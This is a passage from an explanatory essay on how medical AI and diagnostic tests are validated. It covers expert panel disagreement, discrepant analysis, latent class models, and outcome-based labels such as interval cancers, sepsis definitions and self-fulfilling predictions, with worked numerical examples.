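Krause and colleagues had only one panel, so they could not check whether other specialists would have reached the same consensus. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, using 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals. Six radiologists independently read each X-ray for six findings. They then worked as two separate panels of three, and each panel discussed its disagreements anonymously online for up to two rounds. A vote settled any remaining disagreements.

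The table measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the third column of figures, a finding counts as present if any panel member reported it.

| Finding | Two single readers | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, any member | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
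| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The best method depended on why the readers disagreed. Fractures are easy to overlook but hard to deny once someone points them out, so trusting the one reader who saw a fracture worked as well as discussion. Readers disagreed about how much fluid in the lungs was enough to count, and discussion helped. Discussion slightly reduced agreement on nodules, because one panel tended to settle on "possibly".

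Agreement within a panel was weak evidence that its answer was correct. The panels resolved 88% of their internal disagreements within two rounds, but they could reach opposite conclusions. From the same X-ray, one panel concluded that the patient had a collapsed lung and the other that the patient did not, so one of them must have been wrong.

Duggan and colleagues measured reproducibility, meaning whether a second panel would produce the same labels. If two panels disagree, some labels must be wrong, at least where the question has a factual answer. But the panels could also agree and both be wrong, because all six radiologists were looking at the same X-ray and nobody had a CT scan to check it against.

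Shared instructions can also raise agreement without making labels more accurate. For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 people from teams developing medical imaging AI. One team had found that half its labellers read a question one way and half another, which made at least half the data useless. Teams now test detailed guidelines before labelling begins. When the aim is to miss few cases, one clinical specialist advised asking labellers whether a condition can be ruled out. This is sensible, but if the wording makes labellers answer "yes" too often, they will tend to make the same errors and still agree with each other.

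### Mistakes that never reach the panel

Panels are expensive, so researchers often use them only where the model and an expert disagree. Suppose 100 patients have cancer, and the model and the radiologist miss the same 15. The panel never reviews those 15, so the researchers count them as healthy. If the model found 80 of the other 85, they will report a sensitivity of 94%, even if the panel makes no mistakes. The true sensitivity is 80%.

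In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) used this design to test a commercial AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They ran it on CT scans of 3,316 patients and compared its output with the original radiology reports. Reviewers examined the scans of the 95 patients for whom the two disagreed. Where the AI and the report agreed, the researchers accepted the shared answer, including for 2,588 patients whom both had classified as free of clots. They concluded that 717 patients had clots, and that the AI had identified 96.8% of these patients and the radiologists 91.6%.

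If 1% of the 2,588 shared negatives were wrong, about 26 more patients had clots, and sensitivity would be 93.4% for the AI and 88.4% for the radiologists. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not re-read these scans, and argue that mistakes shared by the AI and the radiologists would not affect the comparison. This is true of the difference in the number of clots found. If the reviewers judged the disputed scans correctly, the AI found 37 more clots than the radiologists did, whatever the other scans contain. But both sensitivities depend on the scans that nobody rechecked.

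Laboratory scientists call this practice discrepant analysis, and they have argued about it since at least the 1990s. The FDA accepts that rechecking disagreements can show which of two tests is right more often, but advises against using the results to recalculate accuracy. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) followed that approach, investigating the disputed samples but leaving the accuracy figures unchanged.

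*Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026) compared two tests for respiratory viruses and used a third only on samples where the two disagreed. It treated the result given by two of the three tests as correct. When the first two tests agreed, their result was accepted without a third test, so a mistake they shared could not be detected.

The remedy, which the FDA also recommends, is to recheck some of the agreements as well. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out how to do this using an invented set of 3,000 samples. They grouped the samples by their results on a new test and an old one, then supposed that a perfect but expensive test checked 200 random samples from each group.

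| Result | Samples | Diseased, among the 200 checked | Estimated number diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
| Only the new test positive | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Only the old test positive | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Both tests negative | 400 | 15% | 60 |

On these figures, 2,040 samples are diseased and the new test finds 1,950 of them, a sensitivity of 95.6%. Scoring the new test against the old one alone would have given 90%. Rechecking only the disagreements and trusting the rest would have given 98.6%, because it leaves out the 60 diseased samples that both tests missed and counts 90 healthy ones as correct detections. The design needs 800 expensive tests, while a simple random sample would need about 1,450 to be equally precise.

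When shared mistakes are rare, a small sample may not contain any. If Langius-Wiffen and colleagues had re-read 300 of the 2,588 shared negatives and found no clots, the true rate of missed clots could still plausibly have been as high as 1%, the rate assumed above. The second readers also need information that could reveal what the first reading missed.

Research on symptom checkers, apps that advise people how urgently to seek care, has a similar gap in its evidence. According to *Symptom checkers*, a 2026 survey of this research, none of the studies it covers investigated every user, or even a random sample of those the app gave low priority.

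Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, tried to avoid rechecking agreements by using results from an earlier validation. Their company, Medtronic, was updating a model that checks whether implanted heart monitors have correctly detected an irregular rhythm. They assumed that the old model was as accurate on the new recordings as it had been in that validation. Experts then reviewed only the 307 recordings, out of 4,302, on which the old and new models disagreed, and the researchers added the new model's net gain on these to the old model's score. This gave the new model a specificity of 87.5%, compared with 88.9% on a separate set in which experts reviewed every recording.

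The two figures are close partly because two differences cancelled out. Musgrove and colleagues had assumed that the old model's specificity was 72.7%, but it was 81.4% in the fully reviewed set. Their method also put the improvement at almost 15 percentage points, about twice the 7.5 points in the reviewed set. The two sets came from different patients, so these differences may be partly real. Still, the method's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the outside estimate, and if the earlier validation had counted shared mistakes as correct answers, those mistakes would also distort the new score.

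### An umpire for disagreements

When a hospital only needs to know which of two tests is better, the useful cases are those on which the tests disagree, because cases on which they agree can't show which is better. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, propose settling these disagreements with a "fair umpire", a third source of evidence that may be imperfect but must not be biased towards either test. It could be another kind of test, the patient's exposure to a known cause of the disease, the response to treatment or the later course of the illness.

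Suppose only a model marks one group of 100 patients as diseased, and only a radiologist marks another 100. Of these, 60 of the model's patients and 20 of the radiologist's have the disease. An umpire that detects 70% of disease and gives false alarms for 10% of healthy people would confirm 46 of the model's patients and 22 of the radiologist's. Despite its many mistakes, the umpire still confirms more of the better reader's patients, because its error rates are the same in both groups. A second radiologist looking at the same X-rays would be a biased umpire, because he or she would tend to miss the same lesions as the first.

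An umpire cannot measure how much disease both tests miss, so it cannot provide an estimate of sensitivity. Formal guidance on replacing a reference standard is also scarce. White, Langendam and colleagues screened 5,396 studies in 2026 for *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* and found only 13 that described how to establish a new standard.

### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

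Latent class models need no trusted reference, because they treat the true state of each case as latent, or hidden. Dawid and Skene (1979) and Hui and Walter (1980) showed how to estimate readers' or tests' error rates purely from the pattern of their answers. For yes-or-no labels, Dawid and Skene's procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Give each case a provisional answer, such as the majority vote.
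2. Treat those answers as true, and calculate how often each reader misses disease or raises a false alarm.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each case is diseased, giving more weight to readers who seem reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Three readers provide just enough information for this. Their yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: how common the disease is, and each reader's sensitivity and specificity. Hui and Walter needed only two tests because they applied them to two populations in which the disease was not equally common. That gives six numbers for six unknowns, if each test is equally accurate in both populations.

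The numbers balance only if the readers' errors are independent given each patient's true disease status. Among diseased patients, for example, one reader's miss must not make another's more likely. Hawkins and colleagues call this "a highly questionable assumption in most cases".

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, but only 100 of them have a lesion that shows on an X-ray. Two radiologists each mark 90% of the visible lesions and 2% of all other patients, ill or not. A third test, a perfect scan, identifies all 200. A latent class model fitted to a very large sample with these proportions would produce the estimates below.

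| | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the disease | 20% | 10% |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 46% | 90% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 98% | 98% |
| Perfect scan's sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect scan's specificity | 100% | 89% |

The procedure looks for two groups of patients within which the tests err independently. The groups that fit are patients with a visible lesion and everyone else, so it treats "visible on an X-ray" as the disease and counts the scan's 100 extra detections as false alarms. The fit is perfect, so checking it would not reveal the mistake, and adding patients would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong answer. If an AI had learned to find lesions that radiologists miss, those detections would also be counted as false alarms.

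Newer versions allow errors to be related, but researchers then have to decide how they are related. Versions that fit the data equally well can give different results, so the FDA recommends reporting results under several models and sets of assumptions.

### Keeping disagreement in the score

A panel's final label doesn't show how much its members disagreed. In *Automated Left Ventricular Dimension Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence*, Howard, Stowell and colleagues (2021) kept that information when they tested an AI that measures the heart's main pumping chamber. Thirteen experts each measured 200 ultrasound images twice without seeing one another's answers. The researchers used the median as the reference standard and the experts' spread around it to judge how much error was normal for a competent reader. For the chamber's width, the AI's differences from the median had a standard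 deviation of 3.5 mm, compared with 4.4 mm for individual experts.

Thirteen opinions make it easier to judge whether the AI or an expert is wrong when they differ, and they show which images are hard for everyone. They don't reveal a habit that all the experts share, such as placing one edge of the chamber slightly too far out. Nine of the thirteen experts had also labelled the training images, so the AI could have learned the same habit.

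Stutz and colleagues developed a related approach for classifying skin conditions. If three of five dermatologists diagnose eczema and two diagnose psoriasis, a majority vote makes eczema the correct answer and discards the disagreement. Stutz and colleagues instead treat the diagnoses as evidence for several possible answers and calculate how the model's score varies across them. This represents uncertain cases more accurately. But when all five dermatologists make the same mistake, their agreement makes the wrong label look certain.

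### Panels that have seen the AI's answer

In a 2025 study, Ndiaye and colleagues compared a commercial AI with 11 veterinary radiologists on X-rays from 50 cases involving dogs and cats, and concluded that the AI performed almost as well as the best of them. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticise how the study decided which answers were correct. For each finding, it used the median opinion among the AI itself and the radiologists who had read the case, of whom there were fewer than six on average. If four radiologists were evenly split, the AI's answer would decide the median and so be counted as correct whatever it was.

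The radiologists had a similar advantage, because their own opinions counted too. The method therefore tends to raise everyone's score and does not necessarily favour the AI over the radiologists. Scoring each reader against the consensus of the others would solve this problem, but the study would still lack any surgical, tissue or follow-up results to show whether the consensus was right, a problem Joslyn and colleagues raise.

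An AI can also influence a panel without having a vote. In the study of lung clots, the reviewers could see both the AI's output and the original report when they settled the disputed scans. Of the 60 clots they decided the radiologists had missed, 46 were in the smallest branches of the arteries, where experts often disagree and tend to report clots that aren't there. If the AI's marks had persuaded the reviewers to accept 20 clots that weren't real, removing those 20 would raise the radiologists' sensitivity from 91.6% to 94.3% and shrink the AI's lead from 5.2 points to 2.4. We don't know whether this happened, and seeing the original report could have swayed the reviewers the other way. But the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment adopted suggestions often enough to raise the model's measured accuracy.

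Blinding, or hiding the AI's output from the panel, prevents both problems, but many medical studies do not use it. Of the 53 studies in the review by Bertens and colleagues that described what the panel could see, 21 gave it every available result, including the result of any test being evaluated. Two studies had the panel make each diagnosis twice, first without the new test's result and then with it. This is a useful compromise when the result may contain real information, because researchers can count how many diagnoses it changed.

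Blinding can also be partial. *Eustachian tube dysfunction* (2018) did not show its expert panels the results of the tests it was evaluating, except for one that ear specialists already used routinely. That test could have influenced the diagnoses then used to score it.

Blinding experts to the AI's output leaves in place any errors that didn't come from the AI, and it may not remove all of the AI's influence. A radiologist who has worked with a tool for a year may have come to ignore the faint shadows that it doesn't flag, and would keep ignoring them when its output is hidden. Researchers can reduce this risk by recruiting readers who have never used the tool, or by using labels that experts recorded before it was introduced.

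## Checking a model against what later happened

A panel that rereads a mammogram can repeat the first radiologist's mistake. If the radiologist, the panel and the model all judge the mammogram clear and the woman finds a lump a year later, the lump can show that they were all wrong, because it does not depend on what any of them concluded. An outcome label records a later event like this, such as a death, a biopsy result or a won game. Testing a model against outcome labels avoids circularity only to the extent that experts' judgements played no part in producing them, and in medicine those judgements often play a larger part than is apparent from the label.

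### A stronger Go player that matched professionals less often

The board game Go is an unusually clean case because the rules decide who wins. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned only by playing against itself. For comparison, they trained a second network of the same design on records of human games.

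Both networks take a board position and produce a probability *p* for each possible move and a forecast *v* of the winner, between −1 and 1. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and π is the target for the moves. In the human-trained network, π was 1 for the move a person had played and 0 for every other move, and the forecast term counted for only a hundredth as much, so the network learned what people play. AlphaGo Zero took π from a search that tried 1,600 continuations from each position and returned most often to the moves that led to better forecasts. It set π according to how often the search had tried each move. The results of its own games then corrected the forecasts, so it learned what tends to win.

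| Network | Share of professionals' moves it predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | 49.0% |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 51.3% |

Within its first 24 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was beating a program trained on human games. After three days, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which was first trained on human games and had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online.

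Anyone who had chosen between the first two networks by their agreement with professionals would have picked the weaker player. But the larger AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the smaller one and also matched professionals more often. Agreement was therefore not a reliable guide to strength, and nobody could have known which way it was misleading without playing the games. The paper's table of forecasting errors also gives AlphaGo Zero the smaller error when forecasting who would win professional games, 0.177 against 0.207, although the text states the opposite. If the table is right, this network was better at judging professionals' positions even though it was worse at predicting their moves.

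Even game results can mislead if a program plays only copies of itself. Silver and colleagues note that ratings from such games alone would have been unrealistically high, so they tied the scale to matches against other programs and human champions.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days, and each ended with a score. Doctors see far fewer results, wait much longer for them, and often have to decide what the result was.

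### A diagnosis that surgery could check

In 1971 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds began testing a computer program on patients with sudden abdominal pain. Hasman explains in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that they chose this problem partly because the final diagnosis usually came from an operation. The program used Bayes's theorem, multiplying how common each of seven conditions was by how often each of the patient's symptoms occurred in that condition. These frequencies came from the records of real patients.

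The trial covered 304 patients over 11 months. The program used the information that the registrar, a mid-level doctor, collected on first seeing each patient. The clinical team did not see the program's diagnosis, which matched the final diagnosis in 279 cases (91.8%). The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242 cases (79.6%), despite often arriving hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis and wrongly indicated it in six patients with no serious cause for their pain. The senior clinicians identified 75 of the cases and wrongly suspected appendicitis in 27 such patients.

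If de Dombal had scored the program against the senior clinicians' opinions, at least 37 of its correct diagnoses would have counted as errors, and its agreement could not have exceeded 88%.

The final diagnosis still depended partly on judgement. Nearly half of the patients had "non-specific" pain, meaning that doctors found no cause, and many of these patients went home without an operation. A mild appendicitis that cleared up by itself would have been put in this group. The team also excluded a patient whose diagnosis was still in doubt after surgery. These weaknesses affect a minority of cases and probably don't explain a gap of 12 percentage points.

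Collecting records from thousands of patients was slow, and several researchers at the time thought that doctors could instead estimate how often each symptom occurs in each disease. In a companion study, De Dombal's group collected such estimates and ran the program on them. Hasman reports that the program performed significantly worse with the estimates.

Suppose a sign occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with harmless pain, so it should triple the odds of appendicitis. If clinicians believe the figures are 90% and 10%, the program will multiply the odds by nine. Three such signs, if they are unrelated, will then multiply the odds by 729 instead of 27. Both versions of the program used the same method, so the loss of accuracy came from clinicians' beliefs about the diseases. The researchers could see this loss because they scored the program against confirmed diagnoses.

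A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to a better outcome. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, compared outcomes for 16,737 patients at eight centres before and after the program was introduced. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and deaths fell by 22%. Because the study compared two periods, anything else that changed between them could have contributed. For example, doctors had to fill in a structured form for the program, and Hasman notes that the form by itself seemed to improve their diagnoses. The program was never widely used, largely because it took five minutes per patient and a doctor might see 15 to 20 patients a day.

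### Patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades

Patients can sometimes supply a label that experts cannot. Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a common joint disease, from an X-ray, using a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside it that the grade doesn't measure.

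To study this question, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, the computer scientist Emma Pierson and others trained a network on 25,049 knee X-rays, using the pain score each patient had reported as the label instead of the radiologist's grade. Mullainathan (2021) presented the work in a talk as an example of how much depends on the choice of label. The team tested the network on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's scores reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

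To check whether the network had simply learned to recognise Black patients from their X-rays and predict more pain for them, the team tested it within each racial group. It still predicted pain better than the grades did. The racial mix of the training data also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on mixed groups of the same size.

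Since the network's only input was the X-ray, at least part of the unexplained pain had a visible trace in the knee. Training a model on radiologists' grades would not have rewarded it for detecting that trace.

Pain varies for many reasons, and the network explained only 16% of the variation between knees, compared with 10% for the grades. The team could not say which features the network used. Patients are the best judges of how much their knees hurt, but not of the state of the cartilage. They also reported their pain at about the time of the X-ray, so the study didn't forecast anything, and it can't show whether surgery would help the people the network picked out.

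### Cancers that appear between screenings

Breast screening provides an outcome that readers of the images do not control, which is whether a woman develops an interval cancer. Doctors diagnose an interval cancer after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Often the woman has noticed a symptom.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI system scored the examinations, sent lower-risk ones to one radiologist and higher-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Below, the figures for cancers found at screening come from an expert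 panel's review, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers, total | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
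| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if the trial could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and it passed narrowly. A difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, so the trial shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but not whether it is better. The result is still useful because radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

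Sensitivity rose by more than chance would readily explain. But researchers calculate it as the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have caused harm. The expert panel considers finding the extra cancers a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That seems likely for many of them. For every 1,000 women, though, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the others might have surfaced at a later screening and some might never have surfaced, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell which. If none of the extra cancers would ever have mattered, the sensitivity of AI-supported reading would be about 76%, still slightly above the standard group's.

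Testing on interval cancers can also show when an improvement is mostly closer agreement with radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial system on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. A developer who tested only on cancers found at screening would have reported clear progress without learning that the newer version was no better at spotting the cancers radiologists had passed.

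Outcomes can also be too strict a standard. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined 119 mammograms from a Swiss programme, taken before interval cancers came to light. In 82 of them, the radiologists could find no sign of cancer even in hindsight. Some of those tumours had probably not yet formed or were too small to show, so a reader who missed them did not misread the image. But "no sign" is again the radiologists' opinion, and an AI system may detect something they can't see.

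MASAI is one of few trials of medical AI to follow patients this far. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have run randomised trials of both. Colonoscopy trials mostly count the growths that doctors find during the examination. Removing growths should prevent some cancers, but the trials mostly don't measure how many patients later develop cancer.

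### Sepsis labels built from the model's own inputs

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Quick treatment saves lives, so many groups have built models to predict it. No single test detects sepsis, so researchers usually use a rule to decide which patients had it. The resulting label looks like an outcome because a patient either develops sepsis or doesn't.

Under the current consensus definition, a patient has sepsis if an infection raises their organ failure score by at least two points. The score adds up points for six organ systems according to fixed thresholds. Riezler and Hagmann use the liver as an example. Its points depend only on bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails:

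| Bilirubin (mg/dL) | Liver points |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 | 0 |
| Above 1.2, up to 1.9 | 1 |
| Above 1.9, up to 5.9 | 2 |
| Above 5.9, up to 11.9 | 3 |
| Above 11.9 | 4 |

A model that is given the patient's bilirubin can score almost 100% at predicting the liver points just by learning this table. It will ignore every other input, because none adds anything, and it will fail at a hospital that rarely measures bilirubin. Riezler and Hagmann cite an overview of 22 studies that used machine learning to predict sepsis. All but one of the studies computed their labels from a fixed rule of this kind.

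Predicting a few hours ahead doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Blood values change slowly, and hospitals may measure them only once a day. If researchers fill the gaps by carrying the last value forward, the "future" bilirubin value that sets the label will often be the number the model already received as input.

To detect this circularity, Riezler and Hagmann propose fitting a simple, readable model to the original model's predictions, using only the inputs suspected of defining the label. If the simple model reproduces the predictions almost perfectly, and the other inputs contribute nothing once the suspected ones are included, the original model has probably learned the label's definition. The remedy is to retrain it without the suspected inputs.

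This circularity differs from the one at St George's. A blood test is a measurement that can show a doctor was wrong about how a patient is doing. Here the experts' judgement lies in the thresholds a committee chose, and a high score shows that the model can apply them. A model that forecast a real change in the measurements before it happened would still be useful.

### Models that read the doctors' suspicions

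The other half of the sepsis definition, infection, often depends more directly on doctors' decisions. Hospital databases seldom record when an infection began, so researchers commonly infer the time from when doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. A model may then be predicting those orders from other signs that the doctors were already worried.

The Epic Sepsis Model belongs to Epic, which supplies medical record software to many American hospitals. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested it on about 77,000 adult hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of these stays. When the researchers counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the AUC was 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It fell to 0.47 when they also excluded predictions made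 after clinicians had recognised the illness.

The scores from Epic's sepsis model did no better than chance in the period when a warning could have told doctors something new. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) explains that the model can appear accurate because it makes predictions after patients have received tests or treatments for sepsis. The exact figure depends on the cut-off. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* gives 53% for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. It also reports Epic's reply that other organisations, using different workflows, have published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.

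Both could be true, because a reminder about a patient whom one doctor already suspects of having sepsis might still speed up treatment by the rest of the team. The Michigan figures also come from one health system, and a hospital whose doctors recognise sepsis quickly leaves a model little time to flag patients before they do. But the accuracy that Epic's customers would have seen in an ordinary evaluation came largely from doctors having already suspected sepsis.

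The same can happen when the outcome is beyond dispute. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on the billing records of 42.9 million American hospital admissions. The records listed what staff had done on the first day, such as ordering an electrocardiogram or giving aspirin, along with basic details about the patient and the hospital. They contained no test results, temperatures or blood pressures. The table compares these models with published ones that used full medical records.

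| Outcome | AUC from first-day actions and basic details | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A model can infer from the order alone that the patient is at higher risk, whatever the result. The timing of a test can also indicate risk, since someone who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is usually worried about the patient. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients with normal white blood cell counts from tests at unusual hours were less likely to survive three years than patients with abnormal counts.

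Whether a patient dies doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion, so an AUC of 0.89 for predicting death reflects real accuracy. But the doctor would learn little from the model because it relies on what the doctor already knows, just as someone who has heard from three friends learns nothing from Barnett's student, who polled the same three. The model could even mislead the doctor. If it counts only that a troponin test was ordered, it will keep the risk high even after a normal result has reassured the doctor.

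The comparison does not show that models with full records also rely mainly on doctors' actions, because the two sets of models used different hospitals and patients. Basic details about patients and hospitals, which have little to do with anyone's suspicions, already produced most of the predictive power. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues reasonably conclude that a model should clearly beat these figures before anyone presents it as a guide for individual decisions.

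### When a cost or a biopsy stands for illness

Some outcome labels are accurate but measure the wrong thing. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues examined a program that many American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

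Medical costs depend on whether a patient reached a doctor and what the doctor decided to do, even though they look objective because they come from bills. Mullainathan explains in his slides that Black patients in the United States use less care than white patients at every level of health, partly because they have worse access to it. Suppose patients with a certain illness cost $10,000 a year in one group and $8,000 in another. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank every patient in the second group below equally ill patients in the first. Testing it against actual costs, in any number of new patients, would reveal no error. Mullainathan calls the label the immediate cause of the bias, and adds that people chose it because they often treat use of care and health as the same thing.

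A biopsy is a real outside check on a model that reads X-rays, because a pathologist examining tissue under a microscope gets information that no X-ray contains. It seems much safer to rely on than a bill, but the result is still an expert's reading, as the dermatologist Adewole Adamson and the physician Gilbert Welch pointed out in 2019. Cancer has no definition that a machine could apply to a slide without a pathologist's judgement, and pathologists often disagree about early or borderline growths. They also can't tell from a slide whether a small cancer would ever have harmed the patient.

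How much this matters depends on the model's input. If the model analyzes mammograms, it and the pathologist use different material, so they will seldom make the same mistake on the same patient for the same reason. If it analyzes the microscope slides, the biopsy result is an expert's label for the model's own input, and comparing the two is as circular as comparing two readers of the same X-ray. Adamson and Welch worried that such models would reproduce pathologists' habits at scale, including any tendency to call harmless growths cancer. They suggested having several pathologists label each slide and keeping a separate category for slides on which the pathologists disagree.

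MASAI also depended on pathologists, who confirmed its cancers. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread into surrounding tissue. That makes the result more secure, because the most disputed diagnoses tend to be cancers in situ.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

After a hospital starts using a model, outcomes can also stop being an independent check on it, because its predictions change what doctors do. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can harm patients and still look accurate afterwards.

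Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 200 people with advanced cancer, half with fast-growing tumours and half with slow-growing ones. One year later, 50% of the patients with fast-growing tumours and 70% of those with slow-growing tumours are alive. A model trained on these patients predicts those survival rates. The hospital then decides to withhold radiotherapy from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 60%, to spare them the side effects. But fast-growing tumours respond well to radiotherapy, and without it only 20% of those patients survive a year.

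| | Everyone treated | After the hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours (predicted 50%) | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours (predicted 70%) | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Thirty more people die in each such group of 200, yet the model's AUC improves because the patients it ranked lowest now have even worse outcomes. An auditor who looked only at ranking would recommend keeping the model.

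Checking the predicted percentages would catch the problem at first, because the model predicted 50% survival and only 20% of patients survived. If the developers then retrained it on the new data, it would predict 20%, and both its ranking and its percentages would prove correct in the next audit. By then the records would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours for comparison.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that good calibration, a common standard of quality, can be a sign that using a model has changed nothing. A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 70% chance of survival, about 70% survive. If it is well calibrated both before and after doctors begin to act on it, survival at each level of predicted risk has stayed the same. A useful model should normally become less well calibrated once people act on it.

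It is just as easy to underrate a model when its warnings help prevent what it predicted. If a sepsis alarm leads a nurse to call a doctor, and antibiotics then prevent the illness, the records show an alarm without sepsis. A model that saved many patients in this way would seem to raise many false alarms.

A hospital can avoid both errors by comparing patients whose doctors use the model with similar patients whose doctors don't, as MASAI did. If the cancer hospital had shown the predictions to a random half of its doctors, the extra deaths would have appeared as a difference between the two groups' patients. Such a trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use the model, which is usually what a hospital wants to know. It doesn't measure the model's accuracy separately, and the result may change if doctors later trust the system more or less than they did during the trial.

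### What outcomes cost, and where there are none

An agreement study with a few hundred images and three radiologists takes weeks, whereas the MASAI trial began enrolling women in April 2021 and the last of them completed two years of follow-up by December 2025. The trial screened almost 106,000 women and had 175 interval cancers to compare. If the true rates are the ones observed, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many in all, for an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant reduction.

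Software also changes faster than patients do. MASAI tested version 1.7 of its system, and the Norwegian researchers were already comparing that version with 2.1. The trial's results probably apply roughly to the newer version, but checking this would require another trial or a quicker test, such as comparing how both versions score past mammograms with known outcomes. Using past cases costs less, but they include only the outcomes that somebody recorded, and an expert's earlier decision often determined which outcomes were recorded.

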